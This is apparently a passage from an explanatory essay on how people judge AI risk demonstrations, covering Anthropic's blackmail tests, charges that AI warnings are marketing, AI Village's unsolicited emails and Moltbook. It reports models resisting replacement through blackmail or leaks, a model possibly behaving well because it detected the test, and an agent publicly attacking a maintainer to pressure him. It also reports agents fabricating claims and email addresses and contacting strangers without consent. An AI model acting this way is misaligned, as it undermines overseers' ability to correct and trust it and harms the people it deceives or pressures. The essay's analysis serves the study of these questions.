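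Their other examples show how results get exaggerated as they are retold. GPT-4 became famous for hiring a worker through TaskRabbit and pretending to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for it. In a chess experiment, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games, but the experimenters' definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, so an ordinary blunder could count as one.

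An Anthropic researcher who worked on the blackmail tests welcomed much of this but rejected two points. Summerfield and colleagues had written that Anthropic admitted the tests' artificiality in supplementary materials, but the main report describes it at length. The more important disagreement was about the tests' purpose. Researchers need careful controls to estimate how often a model misbehaves, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that safety training makes a model behave well in every situation, and Anthropic had found many. The researcher argued that even if the model was continuing a story in which blackmail seemed to come next, developers don't want a model that will blackmail people whenever it seems to be in that kind of story.

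That is a good defence of the experiment, but it doesn't support the popular version in which AI systems blackmail people to survive.

One outside critic rewrote Anthropic's blackmail scenario to be more realistic. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in only one of 30 runs, but it resisted its replacement in about half of them, sometimes by leaking the affair to other employees or inventing technical objections. The critic then deleted a line telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that line, the model did not resist in any of ten runs of one rewritten version. Deleting the same line from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

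These trials were small and informal, but they suggest that a single innocent-looking sentence can sometimes determine whether a model resists. A business could easily write such a sentence by accident. *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* argues more broadly that real deployments are full of peculiar instructions and software bugs, so an odd test may be closer to ordinary use than it looks. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts several criticisms of such research but still finds the behaviour concerning.

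### What Anthropic did with the result

The best argument for the tests may be that they exposed a fault in how Anthropic trained its models. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the behaviour mostly came from the original training on text, and later safety training had failed to remove it. Nearly all of that safety training was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own.

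The obvious remedy, training a model on similar scenarios in which it behaved well, reduced its misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Adding the model's reasoning about its values to those scenarios brought the figure down to 3 percent. The company got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. These conversations looked nothing like the test, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations.

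Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on this test. That result deserves as much suspicion as the original 96 percent. Willison quotes the documentation for Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results because the model's output so often identified the scenarios as tests. Later models may therefore have behaved well partly because they detected the test. Anthropic says its checks can't yet rule out catastrophic actions by its models.

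### Which objections a better experiment could answer

Several complaints about the blackmail tests are about faults that researchers could fix. They could leave the decent options open, delete the suspicious sentence, or make the office more realistic. People who raise these objections are arguing about the evidence, and they should change their minds if the behaviour persists after the fault is fixed.

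Other complaints would apply whatever a demonstration showed. A language model is "only predicting text" whether it blackmails someone, declines to, or proves a theorem. Experts can explain the behaviour of any system they understand well enough. Distrust of the demonstrator also applies whatever the result. Summerfield and colleagues, for example, worry about groupthink in a small community of researchers who already expect very powerful AI soon. Such distrust is a good reason to want outsiders to repeat the work.

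The complaint that the AI only pursued the goal it was given can be of either sort. It is a strong objection to experiments that order a model to succeed at all costs. It is weaker against the version of the blackmail test that assigned no goal, though even there the instructions mentioned the model's goals. Someone who still made the complaint after a test without that mention would be hard to satisfy with any experiment. A simple way to tell which sort of complaint it is would be to ask sceptics beforehand what result would change their minds. One of Byrnes's critics volunteered this.

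Some sceptics of AI takeover say that nobody would give such a system real power. This is a claim about people, so no test of a model can answer it. Evidence about what people do with AI agents can, and some already exists. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) mostly describes new simulated failures, found by deliberately searching for them, but it also recounts a real incident. An AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of a programming library after he rejected its code, to pressure him into changing his mind. The agent was running on OpenClaw, software that gives AI agents broad permissions.

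## The charge that warnings are advertising

Better experiments won't persuade someone who thinks a company publishes alarming results to sell its product. Critics make the same charge when researchers simply say they are worried. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, backed him in a public post and put the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took the post for either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

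The charge is easy to make without technical knowledge. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, describes calling fears about powerful AI a "marketing ploy" as a ready-made way to dismiss them. The study suggests this may work especially well after scandals like that of Theranos, the blood-testing company that exaggerated what its technology could do. Critics on the left popularized the argument, but the journalist Garrison Lovely noted in the newsletter Obsolete in late 2024 that the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance had taken up versions of it.

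### Criti-hype

In a 2021 essay faulting technology critics, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Such critics accept a technology's most inflated claims but replace the hope with fear. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel objected in 2024 that progressive academics denounce the harms of technology but then study emerging inventions that hardly anyone uses yet.

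*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI in the United States, describes how early drafts of the European Union's AI Act treated software said to read emotions mainly as a tool of mass manipulation, a fear the paper calls a "wishful worry". Campaigners then got the drafters to concentrate on harms the software was actually causing. Without their work, a law focused on mass manipulation could have missed more mundane uses, such as screening job applicants.

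By 2026 some writers were using "criti-hype" differently. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug, applies it to "hyperbolic self-criticism" by technology companies. A professor with no money in AI can therefore be guilty of criti-hype in Vinsel's sense but not in Jones's. The newer meaning also includes an accusation about motives, which Vinsel's definition did not.

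People who call a warning advertising may mean that the company intended it as marketing, that it sells AI regardless of intent, that it distracts from harms AI already does, or that it helps the company win favourable regulation. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) listed most of these as separate benefits to companies. Each claim needs its own evidence. Proving that Hubinger was sincere, for instance, would rebut only the claim about intent.

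### What companies intend

Internal plans or emails would be the best evidence that a company issues warnings in order to sell. Without them, the timing of the warnings is useful evidence. If executives started warning when they needed money and stopped when they didn't, that would support the charge. People who gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell were probably sincere.

Fear of AI is older than OpenAI and Anthropic, though a company can still use an existing fear for publicity. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that these concerns go back decades and that the story that they are a corporate PR stunt is "demonstrably false", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

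*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) defends Elon Musk with a similar reply, that he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before critics first accused him of warning for profit. The gift itself is better evidence than its date, which is weak evidence because Musk could have had a profit motive before anyone accused him of it.

In February 2015, nearly a year before he and others founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In November 2023, after OpenAI had become a commercial success, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and in September 2024 he published an essay on AI's future that didn't mention extinction. Lovely takes this as evidence against the claim that such warnings are marketing, since a company would be unlikely to drop a good sales pitch as sales took off.

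A commenter on Lovely's article drew the opposite conclusion from the same record. Since OpenAI began as a safety organisation, the commenter argued, Altman could have used fear of extinction to attract money and support, then played it down once caution got in the way of profit. Lovely largely granted that this might have happened, but guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015. Altman's public statements can't settle the matter, because he would have made the same ones either way. Lovely also quotes an employee of a leading lab who had discussed the subject in private with "basically everyone relevant" and found that the concern was usually genuine. That is better evidence than public statements, although it comes from an anonymous colleague.

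Motives are probably mixed. In March 2026, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* quoted Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who thought the bleak talk was partly fundraising, partly self-justification, partly a bid for attention and probably a little ego.

In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport tries to criticize the labs without having to settle their intent. He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the labs believe their own warnings, they should stop work and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money. He calls the practice "doom trolling".

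This is a serious moral argument, but it isn't evidence of insincerity, because people often keep doing things they believe are dangerous. Krueger thinks the executives are scared, would like someone to halt the race, and wrongly assume that nobody can. *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026) suggests another motive, which is that some of them may expect AI to make them immortal if it doesn't kill them.

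### Whether fear sells AI

Several of the better-known critics don't allege bad faith. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He argues that when insiders warn of extinction, they also tell the world that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. In his view, the danger even becomes the reason to build AI, since conscientious people have to do it before the unscrupulous do.

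In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, similarly thinks a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". He points out that AI companies spend enormous sums on an unproven business model and need investors to believe their product is extraordinarily powerful. He jokes that a machine that could end civilisation could surely deal with your work emails.

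The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* adds that studies since the 1940s have found that admitting the weaknesses of a case makes it more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. But admitting a weakness in an argument is very different from telling customers that the product may kill them.

A researcher could test the claim that warnings work as advertising by showing people the same product description or investment pitch with and without a warning and comparing how many buy or invest. Most of the public argument relies on polls and funding rounds instead.

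Polls seem to count against the idea that warnings work as advertising. Axios cited an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26 percent viewed AI positively, and reported that several AI chief executives privately feared a movement to ban it. Smith compares the labs to a door-to-door salesman selling a microwave that will paralyse your family and has a 2 to 25 percent chance of wiping out humanity. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* describes AI founders as baffled that the public believed them. However, people also dislike AI because of jobs and electricity bills, so the poll doesn't prove that the warnings caused the low rating.

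Serazio's own study of more than seventy recent television commercials for AI offers a better clue. The commercials promise to organise your book club or help your child write a fan letter, and their themes include efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. AI companies evidently don't use warnings of extinction when they advertise to ordinary customers.

Investors may respond differently. If AI is dangerous, perhaps only a few companies can build it safely, and Axios considered this an effective fundraising message. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that responsible developers should build the most powerful AI before careless ones do. In September 2026, Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* called the warnings "a massive failure" if they were meant as marketing, because they could bring construction pauses and hurt both labs' plans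 to sell shares. But Amodei had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", and investors still put $30 billion into Anthropic in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion. They had plenty of other reasons to invest, so this doesn't prove that his warnings helped, but the warnings clearly didn't deter them.

Lovely also noted in 2024 that nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, yet Musk was the only current head of a big technology company who had explicitly said that AI could cause extinction. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. If warnings of doom sold products, more of these executives would probably give them. But the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Microsoft and Apple were already rich, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to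 persuade investors to pay for something unproven. Fear may be a good pitch for a start-up even if it is a bad one for an established company.

### Whether warnings distract from present harms

In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argues that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. Luccioni and LaCroix describe how debating whether a future system might escape human control could distract the public from who owns the data, who uses up the water and who gets the profits. The debate could also make conflicts over money and power look like engineering problems, which would leave the decisions to the industry's own experts.

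The charge would be right if concern about present harms fell when extinction was in the news, and wrong if it rose. In 2026 it seems to have risen. Fortune (2026) contrasts Coxon's resignation with that of Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023, when data centres were not a political issue and there was no public backlash to spread his warning. Coxon spoke to people who were already angry. Big Technology also expected the extinction warnings to lead to pauses in data-centre construction, which residents worried about their electricity bills had already been demanding.

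This is only a rough test. Rapid progress in AI could have increased both kinds of concern, and one might still have grown faster without the other. Legislatures also have limited time, so one concern could distract lawmakers from the other even if the public easily worries about both. Experiments can test the effect on individual readers more directly.

### Whether warnings win favourable regulation

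A frightened legislature could help a frontier lab in two ways. It might write rules about distant catastrophes and leave today's products alone, or it might require licences and safety procedures that only rich labs can afford. Luccioni and LaCroix raise the second possibility, but add that it depends on how lawmakers design the rules. Jones observes that the suspicion is now harmful in itself. The essay cites 89 percent public support for regulating AI, yet people suspect labs that ask for regulation of trying to raise their rivals' costs.

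The best evidence for or against the charge would come from lobbying records. The charge would be strong against a lab that warned of extinction, supported rules its competitors couldn't afford, and opposed every rule that would bind it. A lab that supported rules that would cost it more than they cost its rivals would be a good counterexample.

In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which Lovely calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States, and the governor vetoed it. Lovely thinks fear of regulation may be the main reason AI executives had begun to sound more cheerful. He also retells a story from Cade Metz's *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, hoping he would tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

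OpenAI's opposition is the most relevant part of this evidence, because Zuckerberg never issued such warnings. But a company can oppose a strict bill and still lobby for a mild one that suits it. A general verdict on "the labs" is therefore unlikely to be accurate, and anyone who makes the charge should say which bill they mean.

### Expertise and power

An essay in *Prospect* argues that journalists hardly examined Coxon's and Hubinger's claims because they assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." The linguist Emily Bender, whom the essay quotes, objects to "how expertise is being constructed" in such coverage. She says journalists listen in awe to industry insiders, whether hopeful or terrified, and put outside critics in a "sceptics box",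 and she wants many other kinds of expertise to count.

Bender has a good point about estimates of extinction, since training a language model doesn't make someone an authority on epidemics, armies or power grids. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* similarly complains that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields where they imagine it starting.

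Insiders know things that outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models behave and how seriously their managers take safety. A reporter can believe Coxon about the inside of a lab and ask an epidemiologist about the rest. Similarly, Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found the account of how people at the two labs think plausible and disconcerting.

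Seymour objects to the content of the warnings. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his account, researchers use the word "goal" for a regular pattern in a model's output, then slip into treating the pattern as a real cause that could generate further goals, such as staying switched on. This argument would be just as strong or weak if Anthropic had nothing to sell, so it doesn't support the charge of advertising. It is also too weak to refute the warnings, because a system without goals can still cause harm, as a faulty thermostat does when it lets the pipes freeze.

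In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) argue that the real problem is "AI entrenchment" rather than inaccuracy. By entrenchment they mean that the industry gathers power and resources, AI spreads rapidly across sectors, and citizens lose any say in its direction. Critics usually object that hype is false and recommend teaching the public more about AI. Chowdhary and her co-authors instead want opponents to undermine the legitimacy of the people who promote hype and to organise for a different future. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, also criticise the industry, but they think that dismissing AI doom as advertising "falls woefully short" as an explanation.

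By this standard, an accurate warning can do the same damage as a false one if it makes AI seem inevitable and the labs indispensable. Chowdhary and her co-authors are concerned with who gains power, so proof that the danger is real wouldn't answer them. But warnings differ a lot in whom they empower. A lab that warns of disaster and then asks for money to build AI safely may gain power. A warning that leads a state to halt data-centre construction weakens the industry, and campaigners against entrenchment should presumably welcome it. Their remedy of destroying the labs' credibility also carries a risk, because fewer people will listen if a lab then reports a real danger.

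### People with nothing to sell

The advertising charge fits chief executives much better than it fits many others who warn about AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, never went to work for a big technology company. Smith cites a 2023 survey in which roughly a third of about 800 published AI researchers put the probability of extinction or something similarly bad at 10 percent or more, and hardly any of them can have been preparing to sell shares.

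Other people gave up good jobs. Hinton said he left Google to speak more freely, and Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Some gave up less than others, however, as Leike soon joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded his own AI company. Big Technology points out that people can build a good career by speaking out against the labs, with podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, though it adds that this doesn't invalidate the warnings.

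People with nothing to sell can still help those who do. *Views on AI aren't binary* argues that well-meaning academics can unintentionally serve corporate interests whenever they talk about extinction. If Serazio is right about investors, Bengio's warnings may have raised the value of companies he has no stake in.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is a statement or act that is more believable because it would harm someone who didn't mean it. One example is a ten-year guarantee on a washing machine. The maker of a bad machine would have to pay for many repairs, so the guarantee is better evidence of quality than a slogan, which costs every maker the same.

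Bayes' rule applies to warnings as well as to test results. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and a 90 percent chance that a certain speaker would warn about it if it were. How much the warning should change the listener's estimate then depends on how likely the speaker would be to give the same warning if there were no danger.

Suppose AI is dangerous in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds that look identical to the listener, and the speaker warns in 90 of those 100. If the speaker profits from sounding alarmed and would also warn in 80 percent of the 900 safe worlds, they would give 720 false warnings. Only 90 of the 810 warnings would be true, so the listener's belief that AI is dangerous should rise from 10 percent to about 11 percent. If a false warning would instead harm the speaker so much that they would give one in only 10 percent of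 the safe worlds, there would be 90 false warnings and 90 true ones, and the listener's belief should rise to 50 percent.

If *f* is the chance that the speaker would warn when there is no danger, the listener's new estimate of the chance of danger is (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *f*).

| Chance of a warning if there is no danger | Belief in the danger after the warning |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
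| 80% | 11% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |

The inputs are illustrative, and the result also depends on the listener's starting belief. A listener who began at 1 percent would end at about 8 percent even after a warning from the speaker who rarely gives false ones.

The table helps explain why the "marketing ploy" charge is so effective. A critic can discredit a warning without refuting it, by convincing people that the company would have issued it even if AI were safe. The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. If he would say this 90 percent of the time when AI was safe and 80 percent of the time when it was dangerous, a listener who had put the chance of danger at 10 percent should lower it only to 9 percent.

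False warnings can be honest mistakes. A sincere person who sees catastrophe everywhere would usually warn even if AI were safe, so their warning deserves no more weight than a salesman's. Resigning or giving up shares is evidence that someone believes their own warning, but it doesn't make their judgement any better.

Additional warnings help only to the extent that the speakers are independent. Two people who each rarely give false warnings, and who reached their views separately, should together move the listener from 10 percent to 90 percent. Coxon and Hubinger worked for the same company and had probably seen much of the same evidence, so the second warning should add much less than the first.

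A lab could make its warnings more credible by delaying a profitable model, supporting a law that binds it more tightly than its competitors, or giving outside testers full access and letting them publish whatever they find. A company that didn't believe its own warnings would have little reason to do any of these. A more frightening speech doesn't add credibility in the same way, because someone who only wants to raise money can give it too. Altman or Amodei may be sincere, but they can't gain much credibility through words alone as long as their companies could profit from alarm.

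## Two public experiments with AI agents: AI Village and Moltbook

AI Village enraged people even though Sage, the charity behind it, has no AI model to sell. Sage's website, AI Digest, aims to help people "more viscerally understand" what AI can do, according to its *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recommended a $550,000 grant for the site's explainers and demos as part of its work on risks from advanced AI.

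*My pitch for the AI Village* explains a donor's gift of $100,000 to the project. The donor thought that watching agents work would give people a feel for progress that test scores can't, and hoped that a better-informed public would want to end the race to build superhuman AI. The donor's main worry was that the Village might help the labs improve their agents. Another was that people would find the agents adorable and decide that far more powerful ones would be safe. The donor was less concerned about hype, thinking AI companies already had plenty of it. One commenter warned that someone who saw an agent get lost among many Google documents might decide that agents were rubbish. Another thought that help from sympathisers made the test less realistic, and wanted to see whether agents could cold-email people with no connection to AI safety, which they were doing within months.

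### How the agents came to email Rob Pike

Each agent in the Village is a language model with its own computer. The software sends the model a screenshot, the model chooses a click or some typing, and the software carries out the choice and sends another screenshot. Staff set a goal and then mostly leave the agents alone. *How the AI Village works*, by Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, puts the usual number of steering messages at one to four a week. In the early months, viewers could also type into the agents' group chat, where they both helped the agents and played tricks on them. Sage closed the chat to viewers in the summer of 2025, which made it easier to tell which ideas were the agents' own.

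The first goal was to raise money for charity, and the agents raised $1,984. By the autumn they were emailing strangers. When staff told them to reduce global poverty, they built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and promoted it to charities. When the goal changed to creating a popular daily puzzle, they wrote to games journalists. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Most of the emails contained falsehoods. For example, soon after the charity Heifer International turned down the benefits tool, one agent wrote that Heifer had validated it and was deploying it globally.

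Tekofsky mainly wanted to know whether the agents were lying. The team had not yet noticed any agent stating an intention to lie and then doing so. Tekofsky reports that the team later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it would fabricate something and then did.

For Christmas, the goal was to do random acts of kindness. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers, and Willison used the project's public logs to work out how it reached Pike. The agent found one of Pike's code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and added ".patch" to the web address, which reveals the author's email address. It then struggled with Gmail for about six minutes, and three working sessions ended before it sent the message, which thanked Pike for showing that the best solutions often come from removing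 complexity. The agent recorded this as its third act of kindness, after emails to the programming-language designers Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, and began looking for a fourth recipient.

It isn't clear how many people received such emails. It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes a project summary that puts the number in the hundreds and mentions complaints from van Rossum and another programmer, Dan Abramov. The figure probably comes from the Village's timeline, where an AI writes the summaries and can make mistakes. One entry says the emails about poverty received no responses, although Heifer had replied twice. Pike's email was the 59th in that agent's sent folder, but about ten other agents were also at work.

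### What people objected to

Willison objected mainly to the lack of consent. He thought Tekofsky's article on the 300 emails missed the point by focusing on their errors, which he considered inevitable with agents. In his view, only a human should decide to take up a stranger's time, so by that standard an accurate email would have been just as bad.

Binksmith thought the emails had wasted very little time, which seems right for a single message that takes a few seconds to delete. But that doesn't address the concern of Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, about what would happen when everyone had an agent. Hickey had received a thank-you email from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and answered with an open letter. *Thanks AI!* predicts that agents will flood the remaining channels of human communication, so that people will have to treat any message not delivered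 in person with suspicion.

Hickey also mocked the email for expressing "an emotion unfelt". A thank-you letter is some evidence of gratitude because the writer gave up time to write it. An agent can produce hundreds of letters without anyone giving up anything, so they are little evidence that anyone is grateful. A commenter called suralind compared the email to a pay rise of about fifty cents a month that felt like a slap in the face when an employer solemnly announced it to individual workers.

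The largest complaints were about things Sage had little to do with. Pike wrote of trillions spent on toxic equipment. Hickey blamed AI for pirated books and music, ruined education, higher electricity bills, lost entry-level jobs and useless customer service. The Village cost about $10,000 a month to run in mid-2026, so it can't have contributed much to any of these. Both men were angry with the whole industry, and Hickey addressed his letter to "'AI' purveyors". Willison also saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic would email strangers. Anthropic had no part in running the experiment, but the emails were signed with the name of its model.

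Hardly anyone called the demonstration false. Pike and Hickey were angry because an AI agent really had written to them. The closest thing to a factual objection was Hawking's Gizmodo article, *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*. Hawking took the episode as a reminder that AI was not about to become superhuman and called the charity total a modest return. But Sage had never hidden its agents' failures and had published the fundraising total itself.

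Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) sympathises with Pike but also charges him with inconsistency, because he had helped to release one of the first programs of this kind more than forty years earlier. The program, Mark V. Shaney, posted to a newsgroup for single people on Usenet, an early network of discussion forums, and many readers thought a person was writing. It chose each word by taking the last two words it had written, finding places where they occurred together in other people's posts, and picking one of the words that had followed them.

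This is a fair reply to the complaint about consent, since nobody in the newsgroup had agreed to take part either. Pike's experiment was worse in one respect, because the Christmas email identified its sender as an AI and the Usenet posts did not. But a joke in a public forum is different from a message to someone's private address, and the Usenet program didn't need a data centre. The comparison also doesn't address Pike's larger complaint about the industry.

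### How Sage responded

Binksmith replied to Willison on Twitter. Sage had told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email, and Binksmith conceded that the team should have done so when the agents began writing to charities. He explained that the agents had email accounts because the project tests how well they do real-world tasks, such as organising an event. He also wrote that people had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted.

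Willison at first thought an instruction was a weak remedy because Sage could have taken the accounts away. He then realised that an agent with unrestricted use of a web browser could open another account. Sage later required agents to submit the recipient and text of any message to staff, who approve it only if it offers the recipient substantial value. Binksmith says the agents had often overestimated that value or ignored it.

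The new rule provides the human decision Willison wanted, although the recipient still has no say. Staff approval doesn't address Pike's objection to AI's environmental costs. The project has since grown to 27 agents that run for eight hours a day, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It looks like the discussion site Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post, while humans watch. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw. An agent's owner gives it a sign-up link, and the agent then checks the site every few hours and decides whether to post.

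Matt Schlicht, the entrepreneur who founded Moltbook, said that AI had written all the site's code. According to Mediafax's *Moltbook*, which relays an NBC News report, he also said that a bot called Clawd Clawderberg welcomed users, made announcements and deleted spam on its own, and that more than a million people had visited in under a week.

The agents soon appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and begun inventing a secret language. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", meaning a point at which AI progress runs away from human control. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it the most incredible thing he had seen recently that came close to a science-fiction "takeoff". In *Into the mist* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared reading the site to reading Reddit if 90 percent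 of the posters were aliens pretending to be human. Others were frightened or wrote frightening headlines, such as that of Landymore's Futurism article, *Alarm Grows as Social Network Entirely for AI Starts Plotting Against Humans*.

Scott Alexander was fascinated too, but tried to check what he read. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* discusses an agent called Emma that described an experience from the previous year, when its software had been available for a few days at most. Alexander suspected the agent had made the story up, but he found a Reddit post from eight months earlier in which a human told the same story about an assistant named Emma. He couldn't tell whether the agent had kept some record from an earlier version of itself or its owner had told it what to post. He already thought "humanslop", material written by people, was a big problem on the site.

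On 31 January the cloud security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the company's researchers got in within a few minutes and confirmed that they could change content by editing a live post. The database held login credentials for 1.5 million agents, along with 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages. It listed about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple script, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI.

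Critics soon ridiculed Moltbook. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quoted MIT Technology Review's judgement that the site was "more puppetry than autonomy". Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter that mocks inflated claims about AI, called everything about Moltbook hype. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reports that Willison called the content "complete slop" in which agents replayed science fiction from their training data. Karpathy changed his mind and called the site a dumpster fire.

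Harlan Stewart, a safety advocate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, helped debunk the story of plotting agents. He found that several of the most popular screenshots could be traced to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. His institute warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, so the story would have suited his cause, which makes his debunking more believable. Stewart also told reporters, in an article that Fortune (2026) carried, that agents able to do tasks on their own are "not science fiction".

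### How much of Moltbook was autonomous

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate human from machine activity, using the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas posts prompted by its owner should be less regular. Li measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores zero. One with gaps of one hour, one hour and ten hours has the same average gap but scores above 1.

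Among agents with at least five posts, Li counted the 15.3 percent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 percent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The other 29.9 percent fell in between. Li also looked for the first agent to post on each of six viral themes.

| Theme | Timing of the first agent to post it | Fall in its share of content after a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
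| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Manifestos against humanity | In between | 7.2-fold |
| Affectionate talk of "my human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent. The talk of "my human" came from the site's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Even before the shutdown, the manifestos made up only 0.43 percent of posts, or about one in 230.

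Li's percentages are much less certain than they look. Only 9,838 of nearly 56,000 agents had posted enough to classify. A faulty server can make an agent post irregularly without any human involvement, and an agent that posts regularly may be following its owner's order to advertise something every four hours. Li compared the timing scores with the content of the posts and the owners' profiles, and found no association with either. Li takes this to mean that the three measures capture different aspects of human influence, but it also means that the content and profiles don't support the timing method.

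The main support comes from the 44-hour shutdown that followed the security breach, when the site cancelled every agent's login. Li found that 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, and inferred that attentive humans had logged their agents back in. But Li also found an unusually high share of regular agents over the first few days, and explained this by saying that they needed no manual login, so the two explanations can't both be right. The falls in the table are weak evidence too, because the theme that Li attributes to the site's instructions fell more than most of the themes attributed to humans.

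The critics also went too far. OpenClaw agents wake and act on a schedule, yet one expert quoted by MIT Technology Review said that nothing happened on Moltbook without explicit human direction. There were also signs that real agents influenced one another. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents over a month, found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes and that hostile early posts made later replies more hostile. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* describes one agent that seemed to borrow an Islamic idea of sincerity from another that usually reminded its owner of prayer times. Alexander knew of no other agent that had done anything similar.

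Garcia and two colleagues analysed over four million Moltbook posts in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) and found patterns of popularity much like those on human forums. They counted about 185,000 active agents, whereas the site had claimed 2.8 million registered ones by the time it was sold. In Li's data, when one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated about 1% of the time. Humans probably started or encouraged most of what made Moltbook famous, but a large number of real agents were also reading and answering posts, mostly without forming anything like a society.

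### Objections to conduct and objections to truth

People mostly objected to how the organizers ran AI Village, and they were angry about it. Moltbook mostly drew ridicule from people who denied that it showed what its organizers claimed.

Record-keeping explains part of the difference. Sage publishes what its agents do, so Willison could trace the email step by step. On Moltbook even the operators couldn't tell who had written a post, and readers of a screenshot, like viewers of the 1984 train crash, saw a result without the choices behind it. The size of the claims also matters, since Sage claimed only that its agents had done certain things, while Moltbook's admirers thought they were watching the start of a new era.

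The two kinds of objection need different remedies. Asking permission would have dealt with Pike's complaint about consent, while better verification would have helped with doubts about whether Moltbook's screenshots were authentic. People who treat every hostile reaction as disbelief will sometimes offer more evidence to someone who already believes them and is angry for another reason.

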